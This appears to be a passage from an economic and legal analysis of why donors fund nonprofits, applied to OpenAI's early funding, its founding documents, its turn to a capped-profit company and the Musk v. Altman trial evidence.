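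Hwang and Lund study organisations that get most of their income from sales, so they exclude donative nonprofits such as the Salvation Army. Their examples cast doubt on Hansmann's account of customers, but a donor to famine relief still can't judge the food, because someone else receives it. Even for businesses, the objection is not decisive, because founders can have several reasons for choosing an organisational form. Hansmann and Thomsen think, for example, that some founders hand a company to a foundation to settle who will control it after they die.

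Valentinov's *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint* (2006) gave a more general account of purpose that does include donors. To the extent that people work for profit, they don't care what they produce. A nonprofit replaces the profit motive with a mission, but this works only if the people there care about the mission. If they care mainly about money, removing the profits leaves them with no good reason to do what donors want. This agrees with the algebra above, in which the constraint works only if people have some conscience.

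An organisation's purpose might matter most when nobody can foresee what it will have to decide. *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*, a working paper on public services, considers a government that pays others to provide health care or education. No contract can cover every event, so a nonprofit can be the better contractor if its mission is a credible sign that it will keep to the spirit of the agreement when something unexpected happens. OpenAI's early donors had a similar problem because they could not have listed in advance the decisions an AI lab would face.

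### The threat to stop paying

Customers who feel cheated can go elsewhere, and that may protect them better than any legal form. Vlassopoulos (2009) extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model from a single sale to repeated dealings. He found that if firms can sustain reputations, founders prefer the for-profit form and customers still get high quality.

Choi (2015) reached a different answer in *Nonprofit Status and Relational Sanctions*. In Choi's model, quality depends partly on chance, so a bad result might come from skimping or from bad luck. Customers must still punish bad results by withdrawing their business for a while, because otherwise a firm could skimp and blame bad luck. These punishments are expensive for an honest but unlucky firm. A nonprofit gains less from skimping, so a shorter punishment is enough to deter it. This can make the nonprofit form attractive even to a founder who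 cares only about money.

In Choi's model, the nonprofit's advantage grows as the link between investment and quality weakens. The link is presumably weak in AI research, because a good laboratory can spend years on an idea that fails. A donor who sees no results after two years can't tell whether the researchers were lazy, unlucky or about to succeed.

Donors who give in instalments can also punish an organisation by withholding the next one, but this threat works only while the organisation needs their money. When Musk withheld his in 2017, Hoffman stepped in with funding, and from 2019 OpenAI could turn to investors, which weakened donors' power over it.

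Donors do not always use their influence to protect the mission. Hwang and Lund call the resulting harm "donor principal costs". In one of their cases, Hugh Culverhouse committed more than $20 million to the University of Alabama's law school, then sent the dean testy emails about hiring and asked to sit in on classes. The university returned $21.5 million and took his name off the school. In another, Musk argued in 2018 that OpenAI should sell itself to Tesla, and left the board after the lab refused. They allow that his involvement might have helped keep managers to the mission, but it might also have served his other companies. The nondistribution constraint does not protect against this kind of harm, because it restrains managers rather than donors.

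### Evidence from hospitals, nursing homes and day care

If the theory is right, nonprofits should behave better than for-profit firms where patrons can't check quality, and about the same where they can. Chou tested this in 2002, in a study that Malani and David describe, by comparing nursing home residents who had relatives to keep an eye on their care with residents who did not. Nonprofit homes did better than for-profit homes on various health outcomes, but only for residents without family.

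Chou's result fits Hansmann's theory well, but Malani and David had doubts about it. A court could verify many of the outcomes, so they weren't the hidden quality that the theory is about, and Chou didn't allow for differences in price. More puzzling, residents without family did not seem to seek out nonprofit homes, although they had the most to gain, perhaps because they had nobody to help them choose.

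Other research on quality is less favourable, and several systematic reviews found the evidence inconclusive. Philipson reasoned that people who trusted nonprofit nursing homes would pay more for them, but found no statistically significant difference in price. Governments regulate nursing homes heavily, however, so their prices may be a poor measure of trust.

Jones, Propper and Smith (2017), in *Wolves in sheep's clothing*, studied the effect of suddenly giving people better information when they chose an American nursing home. The share of nonprofit homes fell, as some closed and others became for-profit. This suggests some families had used nonprofit status as a substitute for that information. But in the discussion-paper version, the worst nonprofits were the most likely to leave the nonprofit sector, so some bad homes had apparently benefited from the trust that nonprofit status brought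 them. The study therefore supports Hansmann's account of why people wanted nonprofits, but also gives them a reason to trust nonprofits less.

Malani and David ran a simpler test of their own, reasoning that nonprofits should mention their status if it attracts customers. They checked the websites and Yellow Pages listings of more than 1,800 nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes, and nearly 1,000 listings for day care. Fewer than 7.5 percent of nonprofits mentioned their status in the Yellow Pages. A quarter mentioned it on their home page and 30 percent on their "about us" page, while more than 35 percent didn't mention it anywhere on their website.

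Cost doesn't seem to explain this. A five-line listing in Boston cost $130 a month, and adding a word or two to a website costs almost nothing. The marketing directors of three hospitals said they would include nonprofit status in their advertisements, because they thought people viewed it favourably. None of them knew whether their current Yellow Pages advertisements mentioned it.

Malani and David said that their results don't disprove the theory. Well over half of the nonprofits with websites mentioned their status somewhere, and others may have thought people already knew. But the figures make it hard to believe that most hospitals and nursing homes see nonprofit status as one of their main attractions.

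Surveys suggest that people trust nonprofits without thinking much about them. In the surveys from 1985 to 2000 that Malani and David cite, about two thirds of respondents considered nonprofit hospitals more trustworthy. Yet most also thought that for-profit hospitals gave better care, and a third couldn't coherently explain what a nonprofit was. Among parents who used nonprofit day care, only 56 percent knew that their centre was a nonprofit, and 14 percent said this had been important in their choice.

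All of these people were customers. Donors may think differently, and large donors, who often have advisers and lawyers, are more likely to know what kind of organisation they are funding. There is some evidence on how charities treat donors' money, though not on why donors choose them. *Societal trust and the economic behavior of not-for-profit organizations* (Felix, Gaynor and colleagues, 2016) found that nonprofits in societies with higher trust had higher administrative spending and executive pay, and received lower donations. The link between trust and this spending was weaker where auditors oversaw nonprofits more effectively. The study shows an association, so trust may not have caused the spending, but the findings don't support the idea that managers respond to trust by spending less on administration and pay.

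Brian Galle, whose work Hwang and Lund cite, found that overheads and pay were significantly lower at charities where donors had standing to sue. This suggests that the nondistribution constraint is not enough by itself to make a charity trustworthy, since that right should otherwise have made little difference.

### What to expect of a lab's donors

Someone who gave OpenAI a few thousand dollars couldn't negotiate and had little reason to investigate, so the nonprofit form was most of the protection available. Hansmann's theory should apply fairly well to these small donors. Donors who gave tens of millions could ask for a board seat, pay in instalments or insist on written conditions. They probably treated nonprofit status as a minimum requirement, if they cared about it, and concentrated on getting other safeguards.

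Large donors should also have cared a great deal about who ran the lab. The ban on distributing profits is useless against founders with no scruples and unnecessary for those with very strong ones. It is most useful to a donor who thinks the founders are decent but might give in to a large enough temptation.

The absence of nonprofit status from a donor's records doesn't show much about whether the donor cared about it. The three hospital marketing directors thought it mattered but didn't know whether they were advertising it, and a grantmaker might have taken it for granted. A donor's asking what would happen to the nonprofit's assets if the lab ever sought investors would be stronger evidence, because the commitment was weakest on that point.

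## What a donor to an AI lab can and cannot check

A donor to OpenAI in 2016 was paying for AI that would be safe and benefit everyone, perhaps decades later. Buyers in Hansmann's ordinary market can compare, specify and check what they are paying for, but OpenAI's donors could hardly do any of this.

Early donors to OpenAI had almost nothing to compare it with. Open Philanthropy (2017) wanted to work with a group outside universities and government that was openly trying to build world-changing AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, and Google already owned DeepMind. A third company, Vicarious, might have qualified, but it published so much less about its work that Open Philanthropy couldn't tell.

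No one could have written a contract for AI that "benefits everyone", or checked whether a lab had delivered it. Even if AI turns out well, a donor won't know whether the gift contributed, and a refund would be no use after a catastrophe.

Contract failure is worse for donors to an AI lab than for donors to famine relief. CARE's donors can't see the milk they paid for arrive, but they know what a pound of milk is and could in principle send someone to weigh it. An inspector with full access to OpenAI in 2016 would have had no comparable output to measure.

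### Three worries

A donor might fear that the money would enrich insiders instead of paying for research, that the research would be unsafe or speed up a dangerous race between labs, or that the lab would succeed and a few people would capture the results. The nondistribution constraint helps much more with some of these risks than with others.

| Worry | Can a donor check? | Does the constraint help? |
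|---|---|---|
| Private gain | Partly, from public tax returns or a seat on the board | Yes, though insiders can still draw high salaries |
| Unsafe research or a race | Hardly, because even experts disagree about what the research shows | Very little, because people can make mistakes or race without taking a profit |
| Capture by a few | Not until the lab has something valuable to capture | Yes for money, while the constraint lasts, but not for power |

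Private gain is the problem that Hansmann's theory handles best. Donors can see the pay of a charity's directors and best-paid staff in its annual return. But it is harder to judge whether that pay is reasonable at an AI lab than at a relief agency, because the lab competes for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world and can justify very large salaries.

As long as OpenAI's discoveries belonged to the nonprofit, nobody could get rich by owning them, but a ban on distributing profit does not prevent the capture of power. If a charity built AI far ahead of everyone else's, the few people on its board could control it without paying themselves anything. Publishing the research would prevent that, although the companies with the most computers might then gain the most from it.

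The constraint would also have to last until the lab had something valuable to capture. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law review article, describes OpenAI's position that it can't achieve the public good without more private profit than tax exemption allows. A donor in 2016 was therefore relying on a rule that would matter most years later, when the lab would have its strongest reasons to escape the constraint.

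### What outsiders could see

OpenAI's early work was fairly visible. The lab published papers, announced its hires, and released code that other researchers could run, such as Gym, a set of tasks for testing learning programs. In early 2018, it reported on its work in robotics and on the video game Dota, and announced that it would spend more on people and computing power. This was good evidence that capable people were using the money to do real research.

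A lab's published papers are poor evidence about safety. The lab chooses what to publish, and the papers don't show how much of its effort goes into safety, what it plans to build next, or what it would do if a rival pulled ahead.

Outsiders also could not see what legal structure the founders intended for the lab. In November 2017, Greg Brockman wrote in his diary that he didn't "wanna say that we're committed" to the nonprofit, because that would turn out to be a lie if OpenAI became a benefit corporation three months later. Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur quote the entry in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, along with OpenAI's answer that for-profit options were "openly discussed" that year. That might be a fair answer to Musk, who was on the board, but a small donor would not have been part of those discussions.

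### Unsafe research without a profit motive

Critics worried about OpenAI's effect on safety while it was still an ordinary nonprofit. Soon after Open Philanthropy's grant, Hoffman wrote in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was probably not working on problems that mattered much for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, its existence drew attention and money away from the groups that were. This harm, if real, could occur without anyone taking a profit.

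In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) explains more generally why good motives are not enough. Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for dividing the control and profits of a start-up so that the public interest comes before profit. The main examples are OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab structured this way may give power to people with no financial stake in it, cap what its investors can earn, or choose an unusual legal form.

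According to Weiss, managers may harm the public by releasing a dangerous product either because they gain from it (a conflict cost) or because they honestly misjudge it (a competence cost). The nondistribution constraint reduces conflict costs but doesn't make a board better at recognising danger. Directors from outside the lab may be worse at this than the founders, who have spent years on the technology. Weiss adds that before a product exists, outsiders can't verify anything about how risky it will be.

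The founders' advantage over everyone else in judging risk depends on the kind of danger. Software that recommends music may have simple code, and the hard part is foreseeing its effect on culture. If AI picks targets for nuclear missiles, anyone can see what a failure would mean, but judging how likely one is takes technical skill. Donors who feared that advanced AI would escape human control were closer to the missile case, where the founders' advantage is greatest.

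Even a competent and selfless board may release something less safe than it would like. Suppose a lab's product would be worth 5 units to society without a safety feature and 15 with it. The lab is short of cash, and its investor threatens to cut off funding unless it releases the product at once. Closing down would be worth nothing to society, so the board gives in, and society loses the 10 units the feature would have added. If the product were worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the board would rather close, and society would lose the 5 units the safer product would have provided.

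Weiss's example is about investors, but a rival lab could put a board in much the same position. If OpenAI's founders believed a less careful competitor was about to build artificial general intelligence first, they could decide that hurrying was the responsible choice, even with no financial motive.

Limits on profit affect safety, though not always as intended. Weiss separates the two reasons OpenAI gave for capping its investors' returns in 2019. The first was to spread the wealth, which answers the worry about capture. The second was to stop investors and employees from chasing profit at the expense of safety. Weiss doubts the second reason and gives an example in which a cap backfires.

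Two people each own half of a company worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million, because of its cost.

| Owner's cap | If the value falls | If the value rises | Average | Change from not adding the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | Gains $2.5 million |
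| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | No change |

An owner with no cap has a financial reason to support the feature, and an owner with a $50 million cap has a financial reason to oppose it. An owner with a $5 million cap gets the same amount whatever happens, so even a slight concern for the public is enough to determine whether they support the feature.

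A nonprofit's directors may take no profit, which amounts to a cap of zero. So the strict constraint does better here than a loose cap, and this is probably the best argument that it helps with safety. It lets directors follow their conscience, much as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, though conscientious directors can still be wrong about which research is dangerous.

Weiss concludes that these structures are fragile and that policymakers shouldn't assume an "aligned" lab is safer. A donor can be a little less sceptical than a regulator, because part of Weiss's objection is that most start-ups couldn't bear the cost of an unusual structure, and that needn't concern someone funding one famous lab.

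### What experts could tell

Open Philanthropy had already learned how hard it is to judge safety research. In 2016 it considered a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied mathematical problems it thought important for making advanced AI safe. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers review them, commissioned outside reviews from seven professors and a graduate student, and held a day-long meeting to discuss the findings. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

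After reviewing MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy was still "not confident we fully understand" it. It had the impression that the five results amounted to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It recommended $500,000, instead of the $1.5 million a year it would have given to help MIRI grow as fast as possible. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, Open Philanthropy could not learn much about MIRI's progress from the reviews.

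The judgment changed within about a year. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. Logical induction was one of the five results in 2016, but it was the only one that no outsider reviewed, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

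MIRI's work was mathematics, which specialists can at least check for errors. A lab's effect on the safety of the whole field must be harder to judge.

Donors can make checking easier by paying for particular projects. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, invited researchers to propose safety projects. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first round of applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 and published an update on the results a year and a half into the projects. Because each researcher had proposed something specific, a donor could compare the results with the proposals.

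Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for general support and had no such measure. This was partly deliberate, because Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead and preferred a close relationship with an important lab to a bet on one line of research.

### Large donors and small donors

A large donor can hire advisers and visit the lab, which CARE's small donors can't do. It can also bargain for a board seat or pay in instalments. Weiss notes that venture capitalists also use instalments to control the young companies they fund. Hansmann's theory therefore implies that large donors should need the nonprofit form less than small ones do.

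The argument that a board seat protects a donor is convincing when the risk is private gain. A director can read the accounts and object to a salary, so a donor on the board would lose little if the law allowed the lab to pay out profits, at least while the donor stayed on the board.

The argument is less convincing for safety. A director can find out what a lab plans to do but may not know whether the plan is wise, and there are few independent people to ask. Two of the technical advisers who had helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were working at OpenAI by the time of the 2017 grant.

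Monitoring helps prevent capture only while the donor keeps doing it. Open Philanthropy committed money for three years, and the fortune that somebody might capture was much further off. Even large donors therefore had a reason to care about the nonprofit form, because its restrictions might still apply after they had left.

### Holding a lab to a vague mission

Even a donor with full access to a lab needs a standard to judge it by. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* points out that "beneficial AI" is not a precise standard. Few clear legal rules govern how OpenAI's nonprofit must balance safety against income, so its board could, for example, present a military contract as an investment whose returns will pay for charitable work.

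Even sympathetic experts disagreed about what OpenAI's mission required. At its launch, OpenAI emphasised spreading AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, or might increase them if labs turned out to need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the view that some secrecy might be needed, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. A donor who insisted on the original plan could have been asking for something dangerous.

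Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, stresses that a nonprofit's purpose is a binding commitment to the public that the law makes hard to abandon. This protects donors if a lab openly drops its mission, but much less if the lab keeps the mission and reinterprets it, which is easy to do when the mission is to benefit everyone.

### What the funding record should show

If this account is right, the record of who funded the two labs, and on what terms, should bear out several predictions:

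- Large donors to OpenAI should have obtained safeguards of their own, and should have cared more about these than about nonprofit status. A donor who gave millions with no access and no conditions was relying on the legal form or on the founders.
- Donors who valued the constraint should have asked what would happen to OpenAI's assets if it took investors, and should have objected when it loosened the limits on profit. Silence from a donor with a seat on the board would count against Hansmann's theory.
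- Gifts from people without access should have dried up after 2019, when investors could profit from the lab's work. A drop alone wouldn't prove much, because OpenAI also needed gifts less by then, but continued giving would be hard to explain.
- Anthropic's first funders should have been people who knew the founders or could judge their work. Strangers should have come later, once there was a product to try or a return to expect.
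- Funders who worried mainly about safety should have chosen a lab for its people and plans, and been willing to back either a charity or a company.
- Funders who worried mainly about capture should have asked Anthropic for a substitute for the constraint, such as a cap on returns. If they didn't, they may have been less worried about capture than OpenAI's donors were, or have planned to give their own profits away.

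## What OpenAI promised its donors, and whether they relied on it

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and announced it three days later. They described their intentions in the announcement and in a 2016 application for tax exemption, but the certificate of incorporation set the rules.

### The certificate of incorporation

The full text is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the lab sent to California's charity regulator. Article Three gives OpenAI's purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The article says that the technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". (To open-source software is to publish its code so that anyone can use and change it.) It also says that the corporation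 is "not organized for the private gain of any person".

Article Five contains the nondistribution constraint. It irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to these purposes and bars any of the income or assets from ever benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to the government for a public purpose.

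The clauses on private gain are firm, but every American charity has to accept much the same terms to get its tax exemption, so we can't infer much about these founders from them. The open-source clause is less common and much softer. It required OpenAI only to "seek" to publish its technology "when applicable", a condition the certificate doesn't define. Musk also accepted limits on openness. According to OpenAI, he answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI.

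OpenAI's promise of openness did not last long. Simon Willison compared the mission statements in its tax filings and found that in 2018 the lab dropped a line about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In April 2020 it amended the certificate to say it would now seek to "distribute" its technology, according to its motion asking the judge to reject Musk's claims without a trial (OpenAI, 2025).

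The certificate contained nothing about safety. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws that took effect on January 4, 2016 contain no such rule. They give OpenAI "complete control and discretion" over contributions, unless the board decides otherwise in a particular case. Only directors could vote on changes to the certificate, so donors without a board seat had no say in them.

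### The announcement and the tax application

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) presented its nonprofit status as an advantage. It said it would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", and share any patents with the world.

OpenAI's statement that it did not need a financial return was not a promise never to seek one. It also depended on the donors, because a lab that earns nothing can do without a return only while people keep giving. OpenAI addressed this in the announcement by adding that its funders had committed $1 billion.

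OpenAI was more specific when it applied for its tax exemption in September 2016. It told the Internal Revenue Service that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations, and that it intended to keep any intellectual property it developed, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. These statements addressed what Glaeser and Shleifer thought was the weakest point in a nonprofit's commitment, the chance that its founders would later turn it into a business. But they were only plans, and Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer, noted that a charity can change its plans after applying as long as it reports the change on its tax returns, as OpenAI did.

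### Who gave how much

OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, or 13 percent of the $1 billion it had announced. The billion was Musk's idea. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, which Musk thought would sound "hopeless", and he offered to cover whatever nobody else provided. Other donors gave about $95 million, so on a literal reading he owed more than $900 million. He gave about $38 million. Altman told the jury that Musk had "not come through on his promises", as OPB reported. (The announcement did say that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the billion in its first few years.)

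| Source | Amount | Share of all donations (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, mainly gifts of $5 million a quarter, 2016–2017 | About $25.3 million | 19 percent |
| Musk, office rent, September 2016 to September 2020 | $12.7 million | 10 percent |
| Open Philanthropy, if it paid its grant in full | $30 million | 23 percent |
| Everyone else | About $65.2 million | 49 percent |

Musk therefore supplied about 29 percent of the total, though he used to say he had given $100 million (*Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in*, 2023). His share was much larger at first. In November 2017 he complained that he had provided 70 percent of the cash contributions, according to Brockman's notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He had given nearly $28 million by then, so if his percentage was right, OpenAI had raised only about $40 million in two years and received most of its donations after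 he stopped his quarterly gifts.

Musk also complained, with some justification, that people listed as donors on OpenAI's website had given nothing. YC Research, one of the donors named in the announcement, never gave any money. Brockman wrote to Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, that he was personally donating $100,000, but he didn't, according to *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI*. Prospective donors had little way to check even who else was giving.

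Sources differ on how much Altman lent. The tax application lists a $10 million loan from him, while TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* reports that he lent $3.75 million and forgave all of it. The announcement named Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston and the company Infosys, but it is unclear how much each gave, if anything.

OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) lists Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Gabe Newell, Amazon Web Services, Good Ventures and Alameda Research among the major donors that year. By 2021, two years after OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, donations had fallen to $3,066. Hansmann's theory predicts such a collapse, though OpenAI also needed gifts less by then.

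### Gifts without written conditions

Musk made about 60 separate donations, according to testimony in Lawler (2026), in *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up in the Musk v. Altman evidence*. He sent them through YC.org and then through donor-advised funds, and his agreements with these organisations made the contributions "unconditional and irrevocable". OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts recorded no donor-restricted gifts. Its lawyers added that Musk could see these documents and never objected. (The gift with the clearest instructions was four Tesla cars, which Musk meant for four particular employees. They got them.)

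At the trial in April and May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers asked each witness to describe a restriction on Musk's money. None could, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. The witnesses included Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, and Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later sat on OpenAI's board. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had "come nowhere close" to proving that his donations had strings attached (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

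The lack of written conditions matters in law, but it is weak evidence about what reassured Musk. In a charity's accounts, a gift is restricted only if its conditions are narrower than the purposes in the charity's founding documents, so donors who trusted the certificate and added no conditions would appear as unrestricted donors. Hansmann's theory predicts gifts like these, because donors rely on the ban on distributing profits when they can't set enforceable terms for what they want.

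Musk described himself as this kind of donor. Asked whether a lawyer had set terms for his donations, he said no, but added that the founding charter ruled out financial benefit to any person. He also testified that he gave purely for a charitable purpose, according to Quartz (2026). This testimony closely fits Hansmann's theory, but Musk gave it as a plaintiff whose case depended on it, so his behaviour in 2017 is better evidence.

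### Musk's ultimatum

In the summer of 2017 the founders discussed moving OpenAI's work into a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He thought his stake should reflect that he was the largest backer, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In August he stopped his quarterly gifts. Birchall had one ready to send when he heard that the funding was "on pause until they came to terms on the right path moving forward". On September 15, at Musk's direction, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

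Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence. Musk replied within ten minutes that they could go off on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them without a firm commitment, because he would otherwise be "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

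The email is the best evidence that the nonprofit form mattered to any of OpenAI's early donors. Musk was objecting to the people in charge getting rich from a donor's gifts, which the nondistribution constraint is supposed to prevent. But he had just registered a for-profit company himself, so he can't have objected to profit as such.

These positions are consistent if Musk saw the constraint as a substitute for control, as Hansmann's theory suggests patrons without votes should. He was willing to do without the constraint while he expected to own most of the company, and he insisted on the constraint again when the others refused him control.

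OpenAI offers a simpler explanation, that Musk wanted control and used his money as leverage. The pause in August supports this, since it came a month before anyone gave him the assurances he later sued over. The terms that Zilis passed on in October also support it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit colleagues away. The extra seats would have helped him either defend OpenAI's nonprofit status or change it. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to these terms.

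According to Courthouse News, Musk told the jury that Altman had assured him, in conversation and in writing, that OpenAI would stay open-source and remain a charity. Altman's written reply of September 2017 covers the nonprofit structure but not open source. Musk also testified that he gave more than $10 million after these assurances, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. Nearly all of that money must have been rent, because the quarterly gifts had ended. At most, a little over a quarter of his money could have depended on what Altman and Brockman told him that September. He gave the rest earlier, when he had the certificate, the public statements and his own board seat.

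### Musk's conduct before and after

Musk doubted the nonprofit form before he gave anything. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that it was "[p]robably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders.) By July 2017, according to Brockman's notes of a meeting, he thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. In February 2018 he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called it "exactly right".

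Musk testified that in 2017 he began to suspect that he "was being swindled". OpenAI argued that he couldn't have relied on assurances he didn't believe. But people with doubts often carry on once somebody has reassured them, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers left the question for trial. Shortly before the trial began, Musk dropped his fraud claims, which depended on reliance (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The jury decided the remaining claims on whether he had sued in time, so the court never settled whether he had relied on the assurances.

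Musk's behaviour after he left the board is harder to reconcile with reliance. In August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company. Musk didn't reply, and told the jury that he "did not read the fine print". When Birchall saw a term sheet, he described it to Zilis as a "[p]retty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it fitted the story of a noble cause that wasn't about money. He then asked whether Altman would offer Musk a board seat, which suggests that Musk's side still saw control as the remedy.

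Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, a year and a half after it announced the company. He can't have expected much from the lab, since in December 2018 he had put its chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically. He had promised when he left to go on donating, and may simply have been keeping that promise. Also in September 2020, he complained publicly that OpenAI looked like "the opposite of open" and was "essentially captured by Microsoft". At least in these remarks, he was more concerned about secrecy and Microsoft's control than about investors' profits.

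OpenAI says that it offered Musk shares in the capped-profit company several times and that he declined them. This counts in his favour, because a donor who thought of his gifts as an investment would probably have accepted.

### What Brockman and Microsoft's Kevin Scott thought

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit. He connected this with the lab's duty to humanity, with governments that mistrusted companies' advice, and with the research community, but not with donors. In the same email he reported some appetite for donations among the people he had been talking to, and a "very large appetite for investments".

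The nonprofit form may have been meant for recruits as much as for donors. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it hoped its goal and structure would matter most "to the best in the field", and Brockman told Musk that when the lab lost people, it was almost always over pay. A researcher who takes a smaller salary for a mission is in much the same position as a donor.

In September 2017, Brockman asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, he had both a temptation and a conscience, so the constraint could influence him. He testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according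 to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

OpenAI responds that Brockman was considering Musk's demand for a commitment. It says that accepting the commitment and then breaking it would have been dishonest, but that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted it. The full notes make this plausible. They also suggest that Brockman thought it would be wrong to convert the nonprofit *without Musk*, who had paid for so much of it. That obligation to Musk would not have protected the other donors.

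In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that the lab could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Scott was guessing at the donors' motives, but his comment shows what a well-informed outsider would infer from OpenAI's public statements. He might have been surprised to learn that Musk had proposed folding the lab into Tesla only a month before, and that Reid Hoffman would go on to help lead the first round of investment in the capped-profit company.

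### Other reasons to give

OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk about the tax deductions he got for his gifts, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. A deduction returns only part of the money, so it can't explain why anyone gave at all, though it might explain why they gave to a charity. Because American tax law allows the deduction only for gifts to organisations that accept the ban on private benefit, the gifts alone can't show whether a donor cared about the deduction or the ban.

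Rivalry with Google explains more of what Musk did. In February 2016 he warned Sutskever that Google's DeepMind was becoming more likely to succeed every year, and that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. He later told Newell that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and would try to provide one through Tesla. Throughout these years he saw Google as the rival, even as he repeatedly changed his mind about OpenAI's legal form.

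Personal trust and access probably mattered too. Brockman's email to Mayer named well-known people as donors. Musk told the founders he would be happy for them to raise money from people who "just want to get access to me". In their September 20 email, even Brockman and Sutskever credited the nonprofit's success to having both Musk and Altman involved, with Altman as a counterbalance to Musk.

### The donors one by one

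Musk wanted control and settled for the nonprofit form when he couldn't have it. The nonprofit form may have reassured him in 2016, when he was giving $5 million a quarter, but he was also co-chair and could inspect the books. There is little sign that he relied on the nonprofit form after 2017.

Hoffman stepped in when Musk stopped paying, increased his donations in February 2018, and was investing in the capped-profit company about a year later, so he can't have regarded nonprofit status as essential. Altman was running the project and needed no protection from its managers. Amazon Web Services sells computing power, which AI labs buy in large amounts, so it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Microsoft gave OpenAI a discount on computing in 2016, and OpenAI named it as a sponsor in return.

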